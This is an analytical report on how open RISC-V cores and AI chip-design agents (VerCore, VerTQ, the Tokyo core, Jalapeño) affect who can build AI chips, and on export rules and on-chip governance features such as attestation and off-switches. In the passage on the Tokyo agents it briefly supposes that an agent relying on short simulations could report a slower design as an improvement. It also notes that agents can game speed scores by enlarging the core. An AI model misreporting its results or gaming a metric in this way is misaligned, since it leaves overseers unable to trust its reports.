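
By the third session, more than 50 students had taped out their designs. RISC-V International lists 27 teaching assistants who helped them, along with four people who integrated the students' processors into SoCs and five who did the physical design. The students could therefore write a processor, but most of them did not do the stages that followed.

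The ECOS Team, which supports the programme, says that a chip about the size of a Rocket design can now cost 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $14,000), including design, tools and manufacturing. That can't include much in wages. It also leaves out the six years the team spent developing its tools and its three earlier successful tape-outs at 110 nanometres, so it is closer to what another student would pay for a chip than to the total cost of getting to that point.

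Slice-1 is a more ambitious from-scratch design. Halfacree (2026), in *Fursoy's Slice-1 Is a Fully-Open 64-bit RISC-V Chip Design*, describes an out-of-order core that handles two instructions per cycle and boots Linux in simulation. Its developer, a systems engineering specialist called Fursoy, expects it to reach 500 MHz at 45 nanometres but has not yet tried it on an FPGA. Slice-1 is therefore on the lowest rung of the maturity ladder, and nearly all of the physical work remains.

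These cases suggest that the amount of work published RTL saves depends heavily on the core. A simple in-order core saves a capable student a few months. A fast out-of-order core that has been tested for years, such as XiangShan, saves far more, and few small teams could build an equivalent.

Companies that sell chips with open cores seldom publish how many hours those cores saved them. SpacemiT, which uses XiangShan cores, and Synaptics, which uses Google's Coral NPU, are established chip designers, so their products are weak evidence that an open core can let an outsider become a chip company.

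### Allowing for the projects that fail

Teams that give up on a chip usually publish nothing, so a list of cases drawn from papers and press releases will make chip design look easier than it is.

Teaching programmes give a partial correction because some report how many people started. One Student One Chip, a Chinese programme, had 1,753 applicants in its fourth session. According to RISC-V International, 215 continued to the later stages and 16, or about 0.9% of applicants, completed a tape-out. At ETH Zurich, 91% of projects produced a usable layout. Anyone could apply to the Chinese programme online, whereas the Zurich students were enrolled in a course and started from a complete chip, so neither figure is a good estimate of a committed professional team's completion rate.

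Limited funding also affects these numbers. ETH Zurich picked 18 designs as candidates for fabrication but could pay for only five, so it chose the best. The results from those five designs will look better than those of an average project, even if every chip works.

Success also means different things in different reports. The Munich groups counted a finished layout as success, and DTU's chip went to the foundry only in May 2026. A layout can pass every automatic check and still produce a chip that doesn't start. For each case, an analyst should ask how many teams began, how many tape-outs came before the reported one, and whether the finished chip ran useful software.

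Commercial failures are even harder to see, so the Siemens EDA survey is a better guide than company announcements. It still excludes people whose projects ended before anyone could survey them.

### Three kinds of builder

An open design can enable a novice to produce a chip they otherwise couldn't, provided that someone else handles the difficult stages. EnSilica (2026) describes a workshop that required no experience, where more than 120 students each spent a single afternoon preparing a tiny design for a shared manufacturing run. They could do this because the organisers supplied a template and arranged the fabrication.

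That route does not lead to a powerful AI chip. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's MI455X has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies, along with high-bandwidth memory and very fast links. A novice with a free accelerator design would still have to hire experts for almost every remaining stage.

The biggest gains go to a small expert team, which might have a few dozen engineers and tens of millions of dollars, like the start-ups that SemiAnalysis describes. Such a team can do the integration and physical design but can't afford to develop a fast processor and its tests. If an open core saves 30 to 50% of the hardware effort, that could decide whether the team tapes out before its money runs out. The most plausible product is a modest inference chip with ordinary memory, because the team would still lack an open high-bandwidth memory interface and fast links.

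An open design is decisive only if a team has no good alternative. Companies such as SiFive license finished cores with support, and a licence may cost less than repairing and testing a free design. The open core matters more to a team that can't get a licence, perhaps because of sanctions, or that wants to avoid a supplier who insists on governance features.

A state-backed firm also saves time and money by using XiangShan, but it usually could design a processor without it. China has enough engineers to develop its own processors, and Alibaba already sells closed ones. Palma and colleagues estimate that China's design workforce is growing by 6% a year. XiangShan also lets these firms share development and protects them against losing a foreign supplier. The Henan government's *Nation's open-source chip ecosystem to push global collaboration* (2026) describes supply security as one motive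 for the move to open chips, and quotes a technology director at a China Mobile subsidiary who wants computing that is "autonomous and affordable".

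## Adjusting the estimate for AI agents that design chips

The estimates so far assume that people write whatever RTL a builder can't download. AI agents can now write some of it, and two start-ups report that their agents have designed a processor through to a finished layout. If an agent can produce a core comparable to the free ones in a day, a library of free cores saves its users much less work than it used to.

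### From 219 words to a layout in 12 hours

Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, built a processor core called VerCore in December 2025 from a 219-word requirements document. The document specifies a five-stage, in-order core that handles the basic 32-bit RISC-V instructions plus multiplication. The core should run at 1.6 GHz, take at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and, as the overall goal, score as high as possible on CoreMark. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals, a compiler, the reference simulator Spike and OpenROAD, a free set of physical design tools.

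According to Krishna and colleagues, the agent worked in four steps:

1. It wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by tracing instructions through the pipeline cycle by cycle.
2. It wrote each module with its own test bench, and fixed the module until the tests passed.
3. It ran whole programs on the complete core and compared every register write with Spike's.
4. It generated a layout, read the timing reports and rewrote the RTL where signals arrived too late.

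In one bug from the third step, the core failed to discard an instruction when it jumped from address 2008 to 2020. It had fetched the instruction at 200c before jumping, then ran it and wrote to register x5, whereas Spike's next write was to x2. The agent searched the recorded signals with a Python script, found the wrong write and traced it to the logic that clears the pipeline after a jump.

After 12 hours the agent had several versions of the core. The best scored 3,261 on CoreMark at 1.48 GHz, or about 2.2 per MHz. That is about the same as CVA6 in the 22-nanometre comparison and well below Rocket's 2.94 in the older FPGA study.

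The clock speed is less impressive than it sounds. The layout uses ASAP7, an academic kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process but that no foundry uses to make chips. Rocket ran at 1.5 GHz in a real 45-nanometre chip in 2012. The design also leaves out the caches. The paper's title calls VerCore "Linux-capable", but the requirements don't mention interrupts or memory management, which ordinary Linux needs, and the paper doesn't describe booting it.

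People did little during the run, but what they wrote beforehand mattered a great deal. Without the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor, and a novice might not have known to include that limit. The agent also sometimes treated RTL like ordinary software and assumed that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit. It wasted effort on these mistakes before correcting them when it saw the timing reports.

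Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects will still have to guide AI agents that design chips. This conclusion is credible because their company would gain by saying the opposite. Their forecast that expert teams will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months deserves less weight, because they had not yet taped out a chip with their system.

### An accelerator in 80 hours

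*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of the agent that uses models released in April 2026. The agent's largest project was VerTQ, an accelerator for the attention step of a language model. VerTQ sits between the processor and memory and compresses the record of the conversation to less than a quarter of its size. This eases the limit that memory places on how fast a model can answer one user.

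The compression method, TurboQuant, comes from Google. The agent received Google's papers, an existing software version and a request, about a page long, that specified the FPGA and a 125 MHz clock speed. Over 80 hours it chose the architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, connected the simulated hardware to vLLM (a widely used program for running language models) and produced an FPGA layout.

The full version has 5,129 floating-point units. If each does one operation per cycle, the peak is about 0.64 trillion operations per second, slightly more than the peak of one Gemmini array, though in more precise number formats. Krishna and colleagues estimate that the full version would occupy 5.7 square millimetres in TSMC's 16-nanometre process.

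The agent compared each module with a Python model and then simulated all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Compression matters most for long conversations, and Krishna and colleagues would have liked to test a context of 32,000 tokens, but a shortage of servers limited the simulation to 64. They describe a layout and simulations but report no working board.

Arithmetic errors took up much of the debugging. The hardware rounds numbers differently from the Python model, so the agent had to check whether each small discrepancy was harmless. One came from a bug in the unit that computes exponentials, and the agent replaced the formula with a more accurate one.

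In another project, the agent added all-reduce to an open network switch based on a design called Corundum. All-reduce adds up the corrections to the weights from many chips during training, and doing the addition in the switch as the data pass through reduces traffic. The agent finished in about four hours and tested the result with about 23,000 simulated packets, but people had specified the packet format, the buffers, the number of adders and the order in which results should leave the switch.

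This project comes closest to the parts that open designs lack for frontier training, but its switch has only four ports, each moving 64 bits per clock cycle. One port would have to run at 56 GHz to carry everything an H100 can send. Real switches get their speed from partly analogue links, which the agent did not have to design.

Krishna and colleagues say that human review is now the main bottleneck. The only remedy they have found is for designers to set limits on speed, power and area before the agent starts. The agent also tends to propose complicated changes to the RTL when a small change to a layout script would be enough.

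### A supervised design on a real board

Leo Itoh and Junichiro Kadomoto at the University of Tokyo kept people more involved. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, agents started with a simple 32-bit core that finished each instruction in one long clock cycle, and turned it into an out-of-order core that handled three instructions per cycle. A person set the goals, suggested directions such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop. Agents based on GPT, Claude and Qwen models did the detailed design, coding and testing.

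According to the records, the person sent the coordinating agent 11 messages for three of the late improvements. The agents responded with 29 candidate designs, 115 simulations, 40 FPGA layouts and four runs on the board.

The final core scored 5.61 CoreMark per MHz, which Itoh and Kadomoto compare with published figures for two open cores, VexRiscv and NaxRiscv.

| Core | CoreMark per MHz | Clock | CoreMark total | FPGA logic cells |
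|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' starting core | 1.36 | 25 MHz | 34 | – |
| Agents' five-stage core | 2.87 | 100 MHz | 287 | – |
| Agents' final core | 5.61 | 130 MHz | 731 | 30,344 |
| VexRiscv | 2.57 | 200 MHz | 514 | 1,935 |
| NaxRiscv | 5.02 | 155 MHz | 778 | about 13,300 |

The agents' core does the most work per cycle, but NaxRiscv is about 6% faster overall and uses less than half the logic. NaxRiscv's published figures come from a faster grade of FPGA and different memory settings, so the agents' core might be faster on equal hardware, though it would still be much larger. The agents' core also runs only small programs without an operating system, from 32 kilobytes of instruction memory and 64 kilobytes of data memory.

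Itoh and Kadomoto checked the core against a Python model made for the project, not against Spike, so the model and the core could share a mistake.

The most useful result came from a failed change. The agents added a better branch predictor, and the core took fewer cycles in a test of ten CoreMark rounds but 10% more cycles over 8,000 rounds on the board. The slowdown began at round 238 and lasted for the rest of the run.

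The cause was a second predictor, which controls whether a load from memory waits for earlier stores. If the core runs a load too early, it may read an outdated value and have to repeat the load. After one such mistake, this predictor made the load wait every time. Because the load never ran early again, the predictor never detected that the wait was unnecessary. The agents fixed the problem by clearing the predictor's entry after a mistake instead of recording a long wait.

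The board test, including layout, took 24.5 minutes, while the same test in simulation took almost four hours. An agent that relies on short simulations to save time could therefore choose the slower design and report it as an improvement.

### Agents on expert teams

The best evidence from manufactured silicon comes from OpenAI. Its first chip, Jalapeño, runs language models and went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which is the better figure for somebody who doesn't yet have a team. OpenAI also worked with Broadcom, an established chip designer.

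The models improved parts of Jalapeño, a chip that engineers were already designing. According to OpenAI's figures, reported by the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网) in *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), the models' changes shrank the logic of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and that of its matrix unit by about 10%. One new multiplier was 15% smaller and finished in one cycle instead of two. Tests on the finished chip confirmed the gains. Much of this work began in early 2025 with GPT-4o, now a very old model.

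OpenAI's models also rewrote RTL for important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics chip, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. Measures of power, speed and area improved by up to 14%. According to OpenAI, the work took less than five months and would normally take about a year. AMD has put some of the changes into a chip it recently sent for manufacture.

These gains are valuable to OpenAI and AMD, but they are weak evidence of what a novice could do. An open design also has to compete with commercial chips, which agents are improving too.

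The evidence on software, a weak point of the older open accelerators, is more relevant to outsiders. Within two months, OpenAI's team used its coding agent to achieve high performance on Jalapeño with three models that were not in its original plans. On selected blocks of one model, the agent's routines ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as routines written by human experts. Jalapeño's designers deliberately made it easy for AI to program, so an older open accelerator might benefit less.

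OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026) also includes tests on RISC-V cores, in which the models either improve existing designs or design a core from a specification. Scores from the two kinds of test are hard to compare because a published core already contains years of its designers' improvements, which leaves less to gain. A smaller improvement on a published core would therefore not show that starting with published RTL is a disadvantage. Speed scores also need a limit on area, because otherwise a model can score well by making the core bigger, as the Tokyo agents did.

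### How often agents succeed

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) measures how often AI agents succeed at chip design, which a single successful demonstration can't show. It sets 24 digital and nine analogue tasks that run from specification to layout, and separate programs check each result for correct function, timing and manufacturability. In 396 runs of six agents, 25.0% of the final digital designs and 35.2% of the analogue ones passed.

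Some agents had a valid design and then lost it while trying to improve it. Others failed to repair faults they had already diagnosed, or fixed one stage in a way that caused problems in another. The analogue result is relevant because memory interfaces are partly analogue, but passing a benchmark task is much easier than building an interface that moves billions of bits per second on every wire.

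A builder can run an agent more than once. If every run had an independent 25% chance of success, ten runs would produce at least one valid design 94% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks. The builder also needs tests good enough to pick out the design that works.

Nvidia and ChipAgents, a start-up that sells tools for automated chip design, released a harder benchmark in October. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. Fable 5.2 has since replaced that model, so the score may already be out of date.

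*LACE* (2026), an August paper on agents that add instructions to existing cores, judges that no earlier language-model method can generate a whole RISC-V processor with a high success rate. VerCore doesn't contradict this, because Krishna and colleagues report a success but no success rate. *LACE* cites size as one obstacle. The files of CV32E40P, a small open core, total more than 243,000 tokens, more than some models can read at once. Verkor's agent gets around this by keeping notes on the code in a separate memory, and Krishna and colleagues say the agent had no particular trouble with a 13-stage out-of-order processor.

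### Do published designs still matter?

Agents may make published RTL less important because anyone can ask an agent for a new core. VerCore supports this for simple cores. *Frostbite*, a processor from the start-up Architect Labs, suggests the same may be true of more than simple cores. In *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), the company says its AI systems invented a new instruction set and then produced the compiler, the RTL and the final layout. An agent that does this does not need a published RISC-V core.

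Architect Labs reports that its AI-designed processor delivers 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern processor core. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, notes that the comparison is with an in-order core, that the figures predate manufacture, and that the advantage falls to 3.83 times on the 15 programs that the AI had not tuned for. That would still be a very large gain if the manufactured chip achieved it. But a processor with its own instruction set loses most of the software that makes RISC-V cores useful.

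The savings formula shows how agents could change the value of an open core. Suppose that, in the earlier example of an unmodified core, agents cut the RTL work by 90%, verification by 50% and the rest by 10%. These numbers are guesses, like those in the earlier example.

| Stage | Work without agents | Saved by an open core | Work with agents | Saved by an open core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTL | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
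| Verification | 50 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| Everything else | 30 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | **50** | 54 | **17** |

The open core now saves 17 points instead of 50, and 15 of those come from its tests. The result depends mostly on how much agents reduce verification work. The core would save 32 points if they didn't reduce it at all and five if they cut it by 90%.

The opposing view is that agents make open projects more useful. Agents rely on public material at almost every step. VerCore's agent had Spike, the RISC-V manuals and free layout tools, and the agent that built the all-reduce feature started from an open switch. Itoh and Kadomoto used open cores for comparison. *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026), a paper on agents that grow an out-of-order core from a starting design, cites the free test programs that RISC-V developers share. Researchers are also publishing tools for this kind of work,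 such as the open-source framework in *CHIA* (2026).

In the example, agents halve the verification work, which saves 25 points. If they could do that only by using Spike and public tests to find their errors, that material would be worth more than the core itself. But much of it belongs to the open instruction set and would exist even if nobody published a core.

Agents could also make published cores easier to use by doing repairs like those the C910 needed. Such repairs involve connecting and adapting existing code, which Verkor's agent did with the switch and *LACE* automates for new instructions. The builder would still have to verify the repaired core.

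People disagree most about the role of training data. Some in the chip industry argued that VerCore was easy because the models had probably seen open RISC-V cores during training. Krishna and colleagues call that objection "specious". They know of no hardware published for TurboQuant before VerTQ, so they say the agent can't have copied a complete design. It could still have learned from public code how to build parts such as adders and buffers. Nobody has settled the question by training a model without open RTL and comparing the results.

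Even if the objection is right, downloading a core is no more useful to the builder. A model trained on Rocket retains some of that knowledge. Past publication would then have helped everyone who uses the model, but publishing another simple core would add little.

Both views are partly right, but about different kinds of design. A small in-order core has lost much of its value as RTL, since an agent can write one in hours. A fast core with years of testing, such as XiangShan, is still worth a lot because no agent has publicly produced a comparable server core. The best documented out-of-order core designed by an agent has not yet run an operating system. The simple arithmetic array of an AI accelerator is closer to the small core, and four students could already design such an array in a semester.

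### What remains after the agent finishes

The cases stop at different points.

| Case | Starting material | People's part | Main check | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | 219 words, manuals, Spike | Wrote the requirements | Comparison with Spike | Layout for an academic process |
| VerTQ | A page of instructions, papers, a software version | Set the goals and clock speed | Python model; short run of a language model | FPGA layout |
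| Switch with all-reduce | An open switch | Specified the feature in detail | 23,000 simulated packets | FPGA layout |
| Tokyo core | A very simple core | Chose directions and approved work | Python model; full-length runs | Working FPGA board |
| Jalapeño's arithmetic units | Engineers' own designs | Designed the rest of the chip | Tests on the finished chip | Manufactured chip |

Before VerCore's layout can become a chip, somebody has to repeat the physical design with a real foundry's rules. The agent may do much of that work, but a person or company has to sign the foundry's confidentiality agreement. The core also needs caches, a memory interface and input/output.

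Then somebody has to decide whether the design is good enough to manufacture. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set of masks for a 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million, so a wrong decision is expensive. If the agent wrote both the RTL and the tests, the reviewer needs enough expertise to notice what the tests left out.

After manufacture, the chip still has to be packaged, mounted on a test board and powered up for the first time. If it doesn't work, an agent can suggest which signal to measure, but someone in a laboratory has to measure it. The fault may also lie in the board or the power supply, which the agent never simulated.

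Most of the stages that agents leave to the builder are ones that a published core leaves too. The savings from an agent and an open core therefore overlap a great deal, and a builder with both gains much less than their sum. Agents do help more with physical design and software, where open RTL alone offers an accelerator builder little. Agents don't supply high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging or a place in a foundry's production schedule.

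### What working silicon from non-experts would show

People have manufactured agent-designed processors before. Researchers at New York University designed a chip called QTcore-C1 through conversations with GPT-4, according to NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school. Itoh and Kadomoto also mention a RISC-V processor that another team taped out earlier with a system called ChatCPU. Specialists ran both these projects and Jalapeño, so none of them shows that an agent can replace specialists.

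Testing chip-design agents with non-experts has become affordable. In September 2026 the trading firm Jane Street announced, in *Can you design a chip?*, a public competition to design a protocol emulator, a small digital circuit. The competition will use a March 2027 manufacturing run by Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many small designs on one chip. If an entrant with no training used an agent and received a working chip, that would show that agents can take a novice through the digital design of a small chip when a template handles much of the integration, as Tiny Tapeout's does.

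In a more informative demonstration, a team without chip designers would use AI agents to design an accelerator with external memory and have it made on a commercial process. The team would have to report how many runs and tape-outs it needed, and whether anybody at the foundry or a supplier fixed its mistakes. The chip would have to run a real language model at close to the predicted speed. Success would mean that building a modest inference chip still requires money but no longer requires a small expert team. It would also weaken the case that experience with integration and first power-up is scarce. An analyst should then expect many more builders of such chips, whether or not they use a published core.

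## Deciding whether a rule can reach a published design

A government worried about home-made AI chips could restrict the publication of designs, have governance features built into the designs, or have data centres and customers reject chips that can't be shown to comply. Restricting publication is the most direct option, but US export law currently doesn't restrict published designs.

### How US export rules treat a published file

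The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations determine what may leave the US without a licence. They cover goods, technology and software, but not published technology or software. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines technology as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. RTL in an open repository under a permissive licence easily fits this definition.

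The Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) also exempts the results of fundamental research that researchers intend to publish, so university work on a core like BOOM can be outside the rules even before the code goes online.

The rule on published technology has two exceptions. The first is encryption software, which stays controlled unless it meets certain conditions. OpenTitan contains encryption circuits, but a lawyer would need to determine whether their RTL counts as software under this exception. The second is files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make firearms.

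The firearms exception shows that Commerce can keep one kind of file under control even after it is published, but it would be a poor model for open cores. The closest thing in chipmaking to a printable gun file is a finished layout, which open projects ordinarily can't publish for an advanced process. The RTL they do publish is much further from a product.

### What Congress has asked for

Members of Congress have focused on RISC-V. In 2023 Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House select committee on China, said the Commerce Department should require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese entities on RISC-V. The Standard's *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground* calls this the first major effort to limit US companies' work on RISC-V.

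That November, Gallagher and other lawmakers wrote to the Commerce Secretary (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2023). They argued that China uses RISC-V to undermine export controls, because Chinese firms can design advanced chips with an open architecture without a US licence. They cited Biren, a Chinese AI chip company already on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US exporters need a licence to supply. The lawmakers wanted licences partly because applications would show the government who was working with China and on what.

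The Commerce Department replied in April 2024 that it was "working to review potential risks" and considering whether its powers allowed a suitable response, according to Digital Watch's *US is assessing national security threats from China’s adoption of RISC-V*. As of August 2026, the rule on published technology still had no exception for chip designs.

Senator Mark Warner tried a different approach in a September 2025 letter to the head of the department's export control bureau. Warner (2025) acknowledged that the bureau has historically treated most open-source technology as outside its rules. He asked it to consider its "deemed export" authority, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export. He had in mind US firms that contribute to projects that companies on the Entity List help govern. He also wanted guidance for US firms on which open-source organisations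 to join.

Both letters are about Americans who work with Chinese firms, mostly on the standard, and neither contains a request for Commerce to take down a file. A deemed-export rule could reach private engineering discussions, but it would be hard to apply to code that a contributor posts publicly, because publication takes the code outside the regulations. A rule about RISC-V would not affect NVDLA or VTA, which are not RISC-V processors.

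### Why RISC-V International is in Switzerland

Even a rule about the standard would have limited reach, because the association that maintains it moved from the US to Switzerland in March 2020. Accounts of why it moved differ. RISC-V International's *History of RISC-V* says that people around the world had worried in 2018 and 2019 about losing access to the technology, and that the move calmed fears of political disruption. It adds that there was no US export restriction on RISC-V to avoid.

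The move to Switzerland was plainly a precaution against US policy. A Reuters report from before the move, carried in the South China Morning Post as *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*, says that several foreign members had raised concerns about possible US trade curbs. *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says more specifically that the move was meant to avoid possible breaches of US sanctions on Huawei and other Chinese members. These accounts are compatible, since an association can worry about future rules without having broken any.

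Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concludes that the Commerce Department can't stop RISC-V International from publishing standards or keep Chinese companies out of its meetings. The department's only clear option is to restrict what Americans do in the association. Even that would not directly affect open cores, because the association does not support any open hardware projects.

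### China's draft controls

China faces a similar decision about its own technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the restricted items would include design technology for 2.5D AI chips, whose dies sit side by side on a shared base, and 3D AI chips, whose dies are stacked. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.

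AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Beijing's draft rules would require a licence for new open-source exports of restricted technology, though with a simpler procedure. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. In the meantime, exporters have to register certain transfers. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases of their models by 22 October, citing an account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

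The XiangShan code already online would therefore stay unrestricted. A future version would need approval only if it contained a listed technology, and an ordinary processor core doesn't obviously contain one. The draft still controls new releases more tightly than the US rules do. Posting a design normally takes it outside the US regulations, whereas China could require approval before a design is first posted.

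### Weighing a restriction

Supporters of restriction argue that open designs save a rival years of work. CSIS quotes Serge Leef of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who thought RISC-V might save China 20 years of engineering. The Cipher Brief (2025), a national security publication, carries the related argument that Beijing plans to use RISC-V to end its dependence on the West and speed up work on advanced chips.

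CSET sees little threat so far, because the current controls cover AI chips, which typically use their makers' own instruction sets. But the export control bureau does not intend to raise its performance threshold, and ordinary processors will eventually exceed it. An open instruction set could then help China design the processors that the US wanted to withhold.

Existing copies are the biggest obstacle. Thousands of people already have the RTL for Rocket, NVDLA and other open designs, under licences that let them share it, so a restriction could affect only new versions. Restricting new versions might still matter for a fast core, since a copy that nobody updates would slowly become outdated.

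But the fastest open cores aren't American. XiangShan and the C910 come from China, and CVA6 comes from Switzerland and Italy. CSIS describes government-backed RISC-V programmes in India and Brazil, and a six-year, €240 million European project with 38 participants to develop three chiplets. These projects would continue if US institutions stopped publishing cores.

The open accelerators NVDLA, VTA, Gemmini, Voyager and Coral NPU all come from US companies or universities, so a US restriction on new releases could affect most of this field. Such a restriction would achieve little, though, because a small team can design a simple arithmetic array, and AI agents are making that easier.

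A narrow restriction would make more sense than a broad one. Publishing a proven interface to high-bandwidth memory would change the estimates for large AI machines the most, and a government could review such a release beforehand. China's proposed control on 2.5D and 3D chip design is roughly this kind of restriction. For now, however, a foundry's confidentiality agreement normally prevents publication of the most useful parts of such an interface, so a new rule would add little.

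A broad restriction would also hurt US firms. Export Compliance Daily's *Don't Restrict US Participation in RISC-V Chip Standards Talks, ITIF Says* (2024) reports that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned that US firms might have to use a US-only version of RISC-V while everyone else used the global one. They would then have to design expensive chips for both versions.

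CSET cites the 2019 US restrictions on dealings with Huawei as a precedent. US firms had to leave important telecoms standards groups, and the Commerce Department later created an exception so that they could return. CSET also expects some start-ups to move abroad if they can't take part in RISC-V. In bunniestudios' *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, a US hardware designer argues that restrictions would mainly strengthen Arm, which already dominates small processors.

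Security research would suffer too. Jia and colleagues could check CVA6 and XiangShan against the specification only because anyone can read the code. Outsiders can still test a closed chip once it is on sale, but by then it is too late to correct the circuit.

The case for restricting existing designs is very weak. Restricting new ones would be worth considering only if a specific unpublished block would save a capable builder years of work and no foreign group was about to publish something similar.

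### Putting governance features into open designs

A government could instead pay for open designs that include governance features, which would make it cheaper for a small company to comply with a future mandate. Much of the groundwork exists in OpenTitan and in Caliptra, an open root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022. OpenTitan's first production design is a separate security chip, while Caliptra is a block that goes inside a larger chip such as an AI accelerator.

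A root of trust of this kind can supply an identity, a record of what software started, and attestation. In simplified form:

1. During manufacture, the chip receives a random secret, from which it derives an identity key. The manufacturer signs a certificate saying that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. At power-on, a program in read-only memory computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the next piece of software before running it. That software does the same for the piece after it. Engineers call this measured start-up.
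3. The chip derives a new signing key from the secret and the fingerprints, and uses its identity key to vouch for the new one. Changed software therefore leads to a different key.
4. A data centre sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it together with the fingerprints.
5. The data centre checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.

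The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. If a company had installed unapproved firmware, the fingerprint in step 5 would not match.

This procedure shows which software started but not how much computing the accelerator did afterwards. Either the approved software must measure that itself, or the chip needs extra hardware.

Petrie and colleagues propose hardware of this kind, a guarantee processor that would count operations without counting any twice. They call the design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). "Flexible" means the parties could later agree to change the rules it enforces without replacing the chip.

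Ansari considers one enclosed processor easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but notes that it is a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this processor would slow the chip. The slowdown could be serious, because an H100's links to other chips alone carry 900 gigabytes per second.

The people who depend on such a mechanism have good reasons to inspect it. A chip's owner would want to know that the mechanism can't leak trade secrets or shut the chip down without cause. If two rival governments relied on it to verify a treaty, each would want to know that the other had no secret way to control it. Publishing the circuit doesn't have to weaken the protection, because a well-designed system stays secure as long as its keys are secret, even if the circuit is public.

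Readers of the RTL also need to know that the chip matches it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. A change to the masks would appear in every chip made with them, so the sample could be small. The hard part is comparing billions of transistors with the approved layout.

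### How much space an off-switch takes

Petrie's off-switch is a useful test of whether a governance feature would take up too much of the chip. Each security block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser. If the authoriser approves, it returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with each operation the block permits. While the allowance is zero, the block stops a small but essential part of the chip, such as a switch that routes data.

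This kind of chip stops working unless it keeps receiving permission. Petrie chose this approach because a shutdown signal might never reach a chip in a shielded building at an unknown location.

Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000.

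Ten thousand blocks therefore take 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. That is one block for every 8 million transistors, so at the same density an 800-million-transistor chip built from open RTL would have 100 blocks. The blocks would take up the same share of the smaller chip but protect it less, because Petrie's design relies on having thousands of separate blocks.

The estimate is based on a transistor count rather than a finished layout, and wiring and physical defences would add to it. But even if the true figure were four times as high, the blocks would take up only 2% of the chip, so area is not the main obstacle.

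Engineering and operation look harder. Engineers have to place the blocks where they don't slow the clock, and auditors have to confirm that every useful path through the chip depends on several of them. Adding the blocks to an open accelerator would also invalidate its whole-chip tests. Ansari cites a review in which Barnett and colleagues found no working prototype of any on-chip mechanism of this type.

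Somebody would also have to issue the licences. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips and two licences per block per day. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, that comes to 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. Ordinary servers could sign that many, but Petrie wants the signing keys kept in secure hardware modules, which are usually slower. The authoriser would also need backups of its keys, because if it lost every copy, the chips would stop for good. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so a network failure doesn't shut down a data centre.

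Open designs could help with the engineering. Outside researchers can't add experimental blocks to an Nvidia chip, but they can add them to Gemmini, measure the effect on speed and area, and publish the results. A government considering a mandate could fund this work for far less than the cost of a commercial AI chip.

A published governance feature is still optional, because a builder who starts from a copy of the RTL can choose what to include, just as the original project can. Such features therefore mainly help builders who already have a reason to comply.

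### Making the chip prove that it complies

One such reason would be that a chip without valid attestation had nowhere useful to run. This could work even if all the RTL were public, because the RTL doesn't include the manufacturer's signing keys.

Suppose a company publishes the complete RTL of an accelerator, including the root of trust, and another firm manufactures an exact copy. Both chips can sign a data centre's random number. The original chip also has a certificate from the company, while the copy has only a key that nobody recognises. The company creates certificates with a private key that it keeps in its own secure equipment. That key isn't part of the design, so copying the circuit doesn't reproduce it.

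A data centre could refuse to install a chip that fails the check, and the network that links chips for training could block it. A customer could require attestation before sending data to a cloud service. A company that licenses its AI models could send the weights encrypted and release the key only to chips that pass the check.

According to the committee text that Rehman quotes, the security mechanisms in the Chip Security Act must help show whether an exported chip "has been illegally diverted". A chip that somebody builds from open RTL and uses in the same country has not been diverted. An acceptance rule at the data centre would apply to both that chip and a smuggled one.

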